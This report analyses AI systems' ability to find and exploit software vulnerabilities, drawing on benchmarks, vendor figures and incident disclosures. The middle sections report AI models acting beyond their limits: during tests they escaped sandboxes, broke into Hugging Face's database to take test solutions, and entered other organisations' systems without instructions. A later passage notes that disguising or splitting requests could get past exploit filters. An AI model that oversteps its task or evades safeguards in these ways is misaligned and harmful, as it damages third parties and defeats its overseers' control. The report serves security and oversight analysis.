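Hacking contests are one of the few places where failed attacks become public, because the organisers announce the attempts in advance. For its October 2025 event in Ireland, Pwn2Own offered $1 million for an attack on WhatsApp that needed no action from the user. One team signed up and then withdrew, and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, later described the flaws it received from the team as low-risk. This is some evidence that such attacks are hard, but it is weaker than it looks because anyone with a working exploit could have hoped to sell it to a broker for several times the prize.

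The Storm-0558 inquiry gives a rarer view of how a capable attacker responded when a defence began to work. After Microsoft disabled the stolen key on 24 June 2023, it almost immediately saw the group sending deceptive emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes.

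## How AI systems find vulnerabilities, and how accurate they are

The attackers behind Stuxnet and FORCEDENTRY needed skilled people to find the flaws they exploited. AI agents can now do much of that searching. An agent is a language model running inside a program, called a harness, that lets it read files, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a harness for the company's model Claude. It helps Claude map a codebase, start helper agents that scan it, sort the findings and write reports. Harnesses differ, but most follow a similar loop. On the 2013 version of OpenSSL, which still contained Heartbleed, the loop might go like this:

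1. The agent maps the code and notes where data from strangers comes in, such as the functions that handle each type of TLS message.
2. It picks the places where a mistake would do the most damage and reads them closely.
3. In the heartbeat function, it notices the missing length check and suspects that a false length would leak memory.
4. It writes a small program that sends a 24-byte heartbeat with a stated length of 65,535.
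5. It runs this test on a copy of OpenSSL built with a memory checker, a tool that stops a program when it reads outside the memory it has set aside, and reports the line responsible. An ordinary copy might just send the reply, with no sign that anything was wrong.
6. It compares the result with its other findings and merges those with the same cause.
7. It rates the severity. Anyone on the internet can send a heartbeat and the reply may contain secret keys, so the rating should be high.

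The test matters most for accuracy because a language model can easily describe a convincing flaw that doesn't exist, but a reproducible crash is hard to dismiss. Some titles on Anthropic's public list of findings are little more than the checker's output, such as "Heap-buffer-overflow in sha.c:733". Even a reproducible crash can mislead, because the test may call a function in a way that no real program would.

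### What fuzzers, static analysers and AI agents miss

Fuzzers are good at finding memory errors in code that reads files or network messages. They have trouble with flaws that take a long, specific sequence of valid steps to trigger, and they usually miss flaws that don't cause a crash. For example, the encryption library wolfSSL accepted one type of signature if both of its numbers were zero, so anyone could forge one. A fuzzer could try zeros without detecting the flaw, because the library would report a valid signature instead of crashing.

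Static analysis covers code that no test runs, but it finds mainly the mistakes that the tool's developers have described in advance. It can't easily tell who should be allowed to do what. One flaw on Anthropic's list let a stranger become an administrator of the chat server Rocket.Chat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning* quotes the company as saying that Claude traces data through the program and works out how the parts interact, rather than searching for known patterns.

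Most of the flaws on the list are nevertheless the kind fuzzers look for. Of the 95 CVE records public on 2 November 2026, about 70 percent describe memory errors. Some of these errors are in programs that people have fuzzed for years, such as OpenSSL and the network analyser Wireshark. The share among all the flaws Claude found may be lower, because a memory checker makes these errors unusually easy to confirm.

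An AI agent tests only the possibilities it generates, and two scans by the same model often find different flaws. A fuzzer tries inputs that nobody would have thought of, using very little computation for each. The methods can also be combined. In 2024, according to Lbath and colleagues, language models mostly did single steps in processes that people had designed, such as writing the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code it tests.

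### From Big Sleep to Claude Opus 4.6

Google's Big Sleep was among the first AI agents to find a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Google reported in late 2024 that the agent had found one in SQLite, a database.

In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in open-source projects, and the teams' systems had to find and fix them without human help. The systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. The real flaws are better evidence, because planted ones may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The average cost was about $152 per task, and costs soon fell. Lbath and colleagues cite a June 2026 post by the security firm RunSybil about reproducing top results from the contest with publicly available models and $600.

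Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the model had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Some of them had survived decades of expert review, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security* product page.

Language models found under 20 percent of the known vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

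### The Glasswing figures

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May the model had flagged 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) deserved a high or critical rating. The other 493 real flaws (28.1 percent) were less serious than the model had rated them, so the model was clearly better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity.

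Anthropic applied the 62.4 percent rate to all 6,202 candidates and estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. This estimate is reasonable if the 1,752 checked candidates were typical of the rest. The check did not cover the other 16,817 candidates, which the model had rated medium or low.

By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, at all severity levels, and judged 94.2 percent to be real. Anthropic says this "true positive rate" includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. The firms work for Anthropic, which acknowledges that they may sometimes be wrong.

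The partners' own results are larger but harder to check. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the false alarm rate lower than that of human testers.

In October Anthropic reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own open-source scans. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The partners' total comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high. Outsiders cannot examine the flaws or learn how strictly each partner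 verified them. Two partners that use the same library might also have counted the same flaw.

### Results from other companies and open models

Anthropic has published the most numbers, but other systems have reached similar accuracy. Lbath and colleagues collected results from across the field, including these:

| Source of the reports | Date | Who judged them | Share judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
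| RepoAudit, a research agent | May 2025 | Software maintainers | 94% |
| XBOW, a commercial agent | June 2025 | Companies running bug bounties on HackerOne | 72% of 886 |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | May 2026 | A security firm | 96% |
| Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Mostly outside security firms | 90.6% of 1,752 |

Google's Big Sleep had reported 87 flaws by October 2026, and the software's owners had fixed 82 of them, which suggests nearly all were real. Another Google agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. The clearest evidence for OpenAI's models came from an accident in July 2026, when agents the company was testing turned to other organisations' systems without instructions and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in them. Two outside organisations confirmed this.

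Models that anyone can download are close behind the best ones. In April 2026, Google's Chrome team confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. In October, 94.5 percent of the reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote about a production codebase were correct. A company that withholds its best model therefore only delays attackers from getting this ability.

These percentages measure precision, the share of reports that are correct. Lbath and colleagues chose it because people can check every report a system makes, whereas nobody knows how many flaws it missed. An agent that reported a single obvious flaw in a huge program would score 100 percent. A report from a high-precision system deserves attention, but the software may still be unsafe when the system finds nothing.

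### Why the totals disagree

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tried to trace the vulnerabilities Anthropic found in public records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 CVEs up to early November, about 0.5 percent of all CVEs published in 2026. Attackers had used two of the 442. Garrity concluded that "the evidence still doesn't match the launch narrative", as quoted in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

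The partners' figure is almost 300 times Garrity's, but the two counts measure different things:

| Count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Partner survey, April to July | At least 129,000 | Flaws that partners told Anthropic they had verified |
| Candidates, 2 November | 37,966 | Crashes and suspected flaws from Anthropic's scans, before anyone checks them |
| Ledger entries, 2 November | 7,349 | Findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, including duplicates and withdrawn entries |
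| Reports sent, 2 November | 5,087 | Findings that maintainers have received, some unchecked |
| VulnCheck's count, 9 November | 442 | Public CVEs that Garrity could link to Anthropic |

A real flaw can be missing from the last row. If a bank or a cloud company fixes a flaw in its own internal system, there is usually no CVE. Mozilla groups several flaws under one CVE, which is why Firefox could have 271 fixes in one release but only 255 CVEs in the first half of 2026. Even when there is a CVE, it may not mention the AI. Only 43 percent of the 2026 records name a finder, and a company that uses Mythos on its own product can credit its own staff or nobody.

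Lbath and colleagues found some indirect support for this explanation. From January to October 2026, software makers issued 2.8 times as many CVE records for their own products as a year earlier, while third parties issued 1.6 times as many. One would expect this difference if much of the AI searching happens inside the companies that own the code, though those companies may have been using models from any developer.

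Timing also keeps the number of CVEs low. The ledger first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, and adds the details only when the time allowed for a private fix has run out. Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. By Anthropic's count, its findings had received 230 CVEs and 503 advisories on the software-hosting site GitHub, and some findings had both. Four findings on the public list have two CVE numbers each, so CVEs don't correspond exactly to findings. Garrity's total is higher than Anthropic's 230, probably because it draws on more records, including changes to the Linux kernel.

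The 442 is therefore a low minimum. But Garrity is right that the public can't confirm the 129,000. The best-supported large number is the 6,009 findings in open-source software that outside firms had confirmed by November, though some of those describe the same flaw.

### Duplicates within one company's findings

Garrity also counted 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, up from two in September. VulnCheck takes them as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, the duplicates would be valuable evidence about rediscovery.

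Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines "duplicate" differently, as an entry that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. This can happen when two scans find the same flaw, or when one mistake causes crashes in two places. The sudden rise in duplicates came after Anthropic noticed that many of its reported findings were repeats and marked them, which also lowered some of its published totals.

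Such duplicates are almost no help in estimating how soon an outsider would find the same flaw. They also cannot be used in a capture-recapture estimate, because the ledger does not record how many scans covered each program or what each scan found. Flaws that were already known appear elsewhere, some of them among the 419 entries that Anthropic withdrew for various reasons.

Garrity also asks how the rate of true positives could rise to 94.2 percent while so many duplicates appeared. A duplicate is still a real bug, so it counts as a true positive under Anthropic's definition. That definition is consistent, but the 5,276 ledger entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn are a better measure of how many different flaws the company found, though some of them have had no outside check.

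### What curl rejected

The most detailed public test of unreviewed AI reports comes from curl, a data-transfer program used by many devices and applications. In 2025, only about 5 percent of the vulnerability reports the project received were valid, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained about AI-written rubbish. By October 2026, he said the project was receiving many high-quality reports.

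After Anthropic found a high-severity flaw in curl, the project joined OSS Scanner, a service that sends Claude's findings directly to maintainers. On 5 November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports and 23 reports of ordinary bugs at once (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Claude had rated one of the 45 medium severity and the other 44 low. A few days later, VulnCheck reported that, of the first 34, curl had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed nine. By 14 November, the project considered five of the 45 to be vulnerabilities and almost all the rest "just bugs", according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*.

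Five out of 45 is 11 percent, far below 94.2 percent, partly because the definitions differ. As Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), curl rejects a report if the bug poses no security risk or a risk too small to rate as low. Most of the rejected reports therefore described real mistakes in the code. The Linux kernel team, which gives a CVE to almost any fix that might matter for security, could well have accepted many of them.

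Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service skips human review, so curl's batch was probably not among the findings behind the 94.2 percent. The firms also concentrate on findings rated high or critical, while almost all of curl's were rated low.

The curl case is consistent with Anthropic's figure but limits what can be concluded from it. A maintainer who asks for everything the model finds should expect mostly minor bugs, and has to do the sorting that the firms would otherwise do. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, compared with 1,862 that a firm had reviewed first.

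### How much work people still do

Lbath and colleagues rate the autonomy of AI systems on a scale modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. At level 2 the system carries out steps that a person specifies. At level 3 it plans and runs the whole task, but a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck. At level 4 it completes the task on a given target without help, and at level 5 it also chooses its targets and keeps going across many of them.

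They judge that agents first reached level 4 for finding and confirming vulnerabilities in mid-2025, and for writing and checking patches in October 2025. By October 2026, agents running on downloadable models had also reached level 4 for finding and confirming vulnerabilities, and about nine in ten of their results were correct. Only agents at the leading laboratories had shown level 5, in incidents like the one at OpenAI.

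People still have a good deal to do when a system is rated level 4. They usually choose which software to search, and they can check the results afterwards without lowering the system's rating. They must also decide how serious each flaw is in practice, agree on a fix and release it. There is less evidence on AI-written patches than on AI discovery of flaws, and the evidence on checking patches comes mostly from the developers' own reports.

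The rating process also has a weakness. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models read the 1,100 most important sources in full and scored the evidence, including Anthropic's claims about Claude. When two of the authors scored 16 categories themselves, they agreed with the agents on the level of only ten. They then wrote clearer rules and had the agents start again, and this time they agreed on 15. The broad picture is consistent with the independently confirmed results, but the exact dates and levels depend on judgement.

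Anthropic's backlog shows how much work human review takes. By October, six months of scanning had produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, or roughly 1,000 a month. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years. The models added another 11,813 candidates between VulnCheck's September and November updates.

### Flaws in code that people had already tested

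Firefox is the best guide to what these finds imply about true vulnerability density. Experts had already searched it thoroughly, since Mozilla has a security team, pays outsiders for reports and has fuzzed the browser for many years. If Firefox has about 30 million lines of code, the 271 flaws Mozilla found in a single release come to 0.009 per thousand lines. That is four-fifths of the known vulnerability density of Windows NT 4.0 after more than eight years.

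Mozilla had also just searched Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, a good AI model, which found at most 27 flaws. Most of the 271 flaws that Mythos found two releases later were probably already in version 148. An estimate of Firefox's remaining flaws based on the Opus results alone would therefore probably have been far too low. The same could be true of an estimate based on the Mythos results.

Lbath and colleagues also found a rise in old flaws among vulnerabilities whose age is known. Between July and October 2026, the monthly number of high or critical vulnerabilities at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times the 2025 level. Much of that increase followed the overall rise in CVEs. Age is known for most Linux kernel flaws but for only 2 to 3 percent of the others, so the finding may not apply to software in general.

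The most heavily studied programs still contained many flaws that a better searcher could find. Graham argued in 2016 that flaws in these programs had become scarce, which was true only for the people and tools of the time. The number of serious flaws is less certain, because the models overrate severity and most candidates are medium or low even by their own ratings.

A scan of curl by one of the strongest available systems found five confirmed vulnerabilities, none known to be serious, which suggests that serious flaws can be rare in a small, carefully maintained program. But curl was still far from running out of flaws overall. In mid-November, it had 18 CVEs from all sources waiting for its next release.

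## How far AI systems get in building exploits and entering networks

People who say that an AI system "can hack" may mean that it can find a flaw, turn a flaw into a working exploit, or carry an attack through a network whose owners may be watching. With Heartbleed, finding the flaw meant noticing a missing length check, and the exploit was a single message. An attacker who got an administrator's password that way would still have had to reach a company's records without setting off an alarm.

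Finding flaws, building exploits and carrying out whole attacks each need their own test. To test how well an AI system finds flaws, researchers check how many of the flaws it reports are real. To test exploit-building, they put a secret on a test machine where only a successful exploit can read it. To test whole attacks, they build a simulated network and see whether the AI system reaches a goal at the far end.

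A model can be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 5 was better than earlier Opus models at finding vulnerabilities, but Anthropic judged it "substantially behind" Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at exploiting them.

### Building exploits for 898 real flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs such as OpenSSL, 193 in the Linux kernel, and 185 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to make the target run unauthorized code, and proves it has done so by retrieving a secret. Another AI system checks whether the agent used the assigned flaw.

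Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17 percent), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13 percent), and GPT-5.4 on 54. The other four models each succeeded on 15 or fewer.

The agents achieved these results with standard protections such as address randomisation switched off. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on. This stopped most of the exploits, but Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120.

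A failure in this test doesn't show that a flaw is safe. Nobody knows how many of the 898 can be exploited at all, and the time limit also affected the results. With six hours per flaw, Mythos Preview was still exploiting more flaws at the end, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. All runs combined, including the longer ones, produced exploits for 239 flaws.

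The agents also sometimes retrieved the secret by using a flaw other than the assigned one. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of its 226 successes, and GPT-5.5 in 90 of its 210. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw nearby. Sometimes it concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. The software was out of date, so the models' training data may have described some of these flaws. Even so, fixing only the assigned flaw would not have stopped these attacks.

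### Where the attempts fail

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploit-building into 16 steps, grouped in five stages, to show how close a failed attempt came, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't. It tests models on 41 flaws in V8. The agent gets the patch for each flaw and has three attempts of 300 turns each (a turn is one round of thinking and one action). V8's normal protections stay on, including an internal sandbox that confines a corrupted program to one region of memory.

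The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one attempt:

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| Gain some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Reach memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
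| Run the attacker's code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

V8's sandbox stopped nearly every model publicly available at the time. GPT-5.5 used one flaw to run its own code when the researchers gave it OpenAI's software for coding agents, but no other public model did so under any conditions. Mythos Preview usually managed to run its own code if it could reach memory outside the sandbox.

Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified the results. The test ran V8 outside a browser, so the models did not also have to escape Chrome's own sandbox.

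### What newer models score

These results were out of date within months. The September 2026 scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* are much higher:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
| Mythos 5 | – | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

OpenAI tested its own two models on ExploitGym without a time limit, so extra time may explain part of the rise. But Astra's rate is well over twice Mythos Preview's 17 percent, and OpenAI says the models are fast enough that the limit makes little difference.

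The perfect score on ExploitBench is harder to interpret, since a model may have learned about old flaws in training. OpenAI therefore made a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that were at most three months old. Astra scored 39.0 percent. Sol scored 5.5 percent, or 11.5 percent when the limit on turns interfered less. The new test may also be harder, because it includes official Chrome releases and some of the flaws may not allow an attacker to run code. The 39 percent score is the better guide to what Astra could do with a recently disclosed flaw. Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during this test.

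Astra's performance against the best-protected targets is less clear. OpenAI reports that, in expert-led tests without the usual safeguards, the model used unknown flaws to run code in "hardened browsers". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Irregular gave the model 226 objectives on current software and devices, without planting any flaws. Astra achieved 86, but none in the most difficult group. Sol achieved 34.

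The two accounts may be compatible. In Irregular's tests, Astra exploited a previously unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but with the browser's sandbox turned off. OpenAI's phrase could describe code that runs inside a hardened browser without escaping its sandbox. If so, neither company has shown Astra completing the kind of exploit chain that brokers pay millions for.

### Simulated networks

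The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI agents on whole attacks against simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. An agent has to complete many steps in order, and an early mistake can leave it unable to continue. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges.

Later models have done about as well. *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital, reports that the institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three ranges. On "The Last Ones", which simulates a company's network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, a result comparable to those of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic had not trained Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity, so this ability seems to come with general skill at long tasks.

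But the ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, points out that the networks in the institute's tests of Mythos Preview had poor defences and that the model was not penalised for noisy behaviour. Noise can matter more than anything else in a real attack, since a single alert exposed the Storm-0558 intrusion. An attack like that would count as a complete success in a test without active defenders and alarms.

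Irregular's results suggest that AI systems are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other attack skills. On ten scenarios that require a long series of steps, the newer model, Astra, had an average success rate of 59 percent, up from 27 percent for Sol. On short tasks, Astra scored 100 percent in both network attacks and exploit-building, but only 52 percent in evasion, compared with Sol's 51. There were only 22 short tasks in all, so the finding is tentative. The UK institute's ranges did not require evasion.

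### Intrusions into real systems

In 2026, AI systems being tested broke into systems outside the test. In the best-documented case, OpenAI was using ExploitGym in July to test several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. It had turned off the filters that normally block exploit development. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could obtain software packages through an intermediary program. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in that program.

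According to OpenAI (2026), the models then entered the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took solutions to the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They also used publicly exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services.

Hugging Face's security staff and their own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team noticed the activity independently. OpenAI reported the vulnerability to the program's maker and tightened its own controls. It also paused some of its AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said in a later technical report that the behaviour behind the breach had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier. The company called the incident as much a failure of alignment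 (the models did not pursue what their developers wanted) as a failure of security.

This case partly addresses the limits of the simulated networks, because Hugging Face had real defenders and the models did not have its source code. It shows that AI agents can get into such a company and that defenders can catch them, but one incident can't show how often either would happen.

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which is detailed in its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration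 mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic notified everyone affected and searched 481 million records of model activity, but found no other case as serious.

The UK institute's case was different because its staff had deliberately left internet access on, which was then their standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). No technical barrier separated the model from outside systems, so the institute relied on it to stay within its task. The institute no longer allows internet access by default. OpenAI says the institute also told it about 19 out-of-scope events in a test that began on 25 July. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

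The OpenAI case is the strongest evidence of skill because the models had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet. The barrier was missing in the other cases, so those cases are better evidence of whether models stay within their instructions than of skill.

Developers report progress on that problem. On a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, finds vulnerabilities better than its predecessor but tries to escape from sandboxes less often (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). This progress makes accidents less likely but doesn't protect against an attacker who instructs a model to break in.

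### How attackers use AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes someone developed with AI. The exploit, a short program, bypassed two-factor authentication (the login check beyond a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. A criminal group that had the exploit planned to use it against many victims at once. Google helped the tool's maker fix the flaw before the attack began, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

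Google has "high confidence" that an AI model both found the flaw and turned it into an exploit. Its evidence includes the exploit's textbook formatting, tutorial-like comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. The flaw was a logic error in the targeted software, which fits Google's view, but human experts find such errors too. Google does not think the group used Gemini, Google's own model.

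Google has more direct evidence of other uses. A group linked to China told Gemini to act as a security auditor and used it to study the software in TP-Link's network devices. Google runs Gemini, so it could presumably see these requests. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Both cases show that state-backed attackers use AI for this work, but not that the work led to a successful break-in.

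In November, Google found an AI framework that analyses security patches and generates exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). A patch shows which lines the developers changed, so attackers can use it to find the flaw and target machines that have not installed the patch. ExploitBench tests nearly the same task, and its results make it plausible that such a framework could work. The discovery shows what the framework was built to do, but not who built it or whether anyone has used its exploits against a real target.

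These few cases probably understate how much attackers use AI. A group that removed the tutorial-like comments from its code, or ran a model on its own computers, would leave much less for Google to notice.

### What an attempt costs

On ExploitGym, an average attempt with GPT-5.5 cost about $35 and took 70 minutes. Most attempts failed, so the cost per working exploit was higher:

898 × $34.55 / 120 = about $260

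On ExploitBench, where V8's protections were on, an attempt with Mythos Preview cost about $204. It made three attempts on each of the 41 flaws and succeeded on 18 of them:

41 × 3 × $203.93 / 18 = about $1,400 per exploited flaw

Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for such a flaw, even if a patch already exists. RAND's median of 22 days to build an exploit comes to about $12,700 at the labour rate it assumed. RAND's exploits had to be reliable against real targets, so the comparison overstates the AI systems' cost advantage. Even after a large correction, they would still be cheaper than an expert, at least for the flaws they can exploit.

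Attacks on whole networks cost more. The UK institute ran its tests of Opus 5 at 100 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, an attempt would cost between $800 and $4,000 before any discounts. A criminal group could afford that and could try again after a failure.

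### What safeguards block

Companies that run their own models can refuse requests for exploits. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with its usual filters on, it produced no exploits, and in 88 percent of cases the filters stopped it before its first action. In an OpenAI test of exploit-related work, the standard version of GPT-5.6 completed 1.5 percent of the requests and a version for vetted security professionals completed 95 percent, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The standard version's low rate therefore reflects its safeguards and is a poor measure of what the model can do.

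The companies block exploit-building more strictly than discovery. At launch, GPT-6 Astra would review code for flaws and help fix them, but would not write even a demonstration exploit. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says anyone may use it to search source code for vulnerabilities. This helps defenders, who can often fix a flaw without building an exploit for it. But an attacker could use one of these models to find a flaw, then build the exploit by hand or with a model that lacks these limits.

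The tests of GPT-5.5's filters also used ordinary prompts. Someone who disguised the purpose of a request, or split it into harmless-looking pieces, might have got further. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity bypass of Fable 5.1's safeguards. That is reassuring about the model's early weeks, but someone could still find one.

### How far behind the open models are

Safeguards of this kind don't work on open-weight models, which people can download, modify and run on their own computers, where no company can monitor their requests. Developers can train such models to refuse, and one of them, GLM-5.1, declined 23 of the ExploitGym tasks, but users can retrain the model.

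Lbath and colleagues found that these models soon caught up at finding and confirming vulnerabilities, but building exploits has been harder for them. In the May ExploitBench results, GLM-5.1 gained some control inside V8's sandbox on only 3 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 did so on none.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines several security tests into one index. In June it concluded from the index that Mythos Preview was a large jump in the ability to exploit flaws. In October it estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The gap in a single skill can be larger than this overall estimate, and the May results suggest that this may be true of exploit-building.

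If the estimate holds for building exploits, attackers should have been able to download a model about as capable as Mythos Preview by November 2026, and should be able to download one comparable to GPT-6 Astra by about April 2027.

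## Whether finding and fixing flaws uses up the supply

A software maker can run the same models as an attacker and can start earlier, because it has the code before the product ships. If the maker fixed nearly every flaw, even an attacker with a better model would have little left to exploit. When people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear, the number remaining falls, which is called depletion. Researchers were already looking for depletion in 2004, and three early studies came to different conclusions.

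### Three early studies

Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), asked whether the search for flaws was worth its cost. Publishing a flaw has a price, because attackers can then use it against everyone who has not installed the fix. Keeping quiet is worse only if an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case a period of secret attacks comes first, and the public attacks follow anyway. If p is the chance that an attacker finds it, publishing pays when

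p × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

Suppose the secret attacks would do a fifth as much damage as the public ones. Then p has to exceed 1/1.2, or 83 percent.

Rescorla argued that p, the probability that someone will rediscover a given flaw, depends on whether researchers are depleting the supply of flaws. If they are, someone will eventually find most flaws. If the supply is so large that their work doesn't noticeably reduce it, others are unlikely to find a particular flaw again, and publishing it mostly causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

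Rescorla tested for depletion using reports in the forerunner of the National Vulnerability Database. If flaws were running out, reports about a given release should have become rarer as it aged. Reports did not clearly decline for any of the four operating systems Rescorla checked: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

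Pooling all 1,391 flaws did produce a downward curve, but the curve is misleading because the newest programs had not existed long enough to contain old flaws. Taken at face value, it means that people find half the flaws in 2.8 years, though the paper also gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another. Rescorla thought that publishing flaws was hardly worthwhile even at that speed, because damage several years away counts for less than damage today. The paper recommends moving some effort from finding flaws to faster patching and better recovery.

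This advice depends on rediscovery being rare. AI systems can often find flaws that another AI system has already found, so rediscovery is probably more common today, and the case for fixing and publishing flaws is stronger.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first. They traced each of 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years back to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 (62 percent) were already in the first version studied. Similarly, 61 percent of the lines of code in the last version had not changed since the first.

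Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant but slow decline. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and from the only one that fitted, they estimated that 67.6 percent of the old flaws had been found by the end of the study, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

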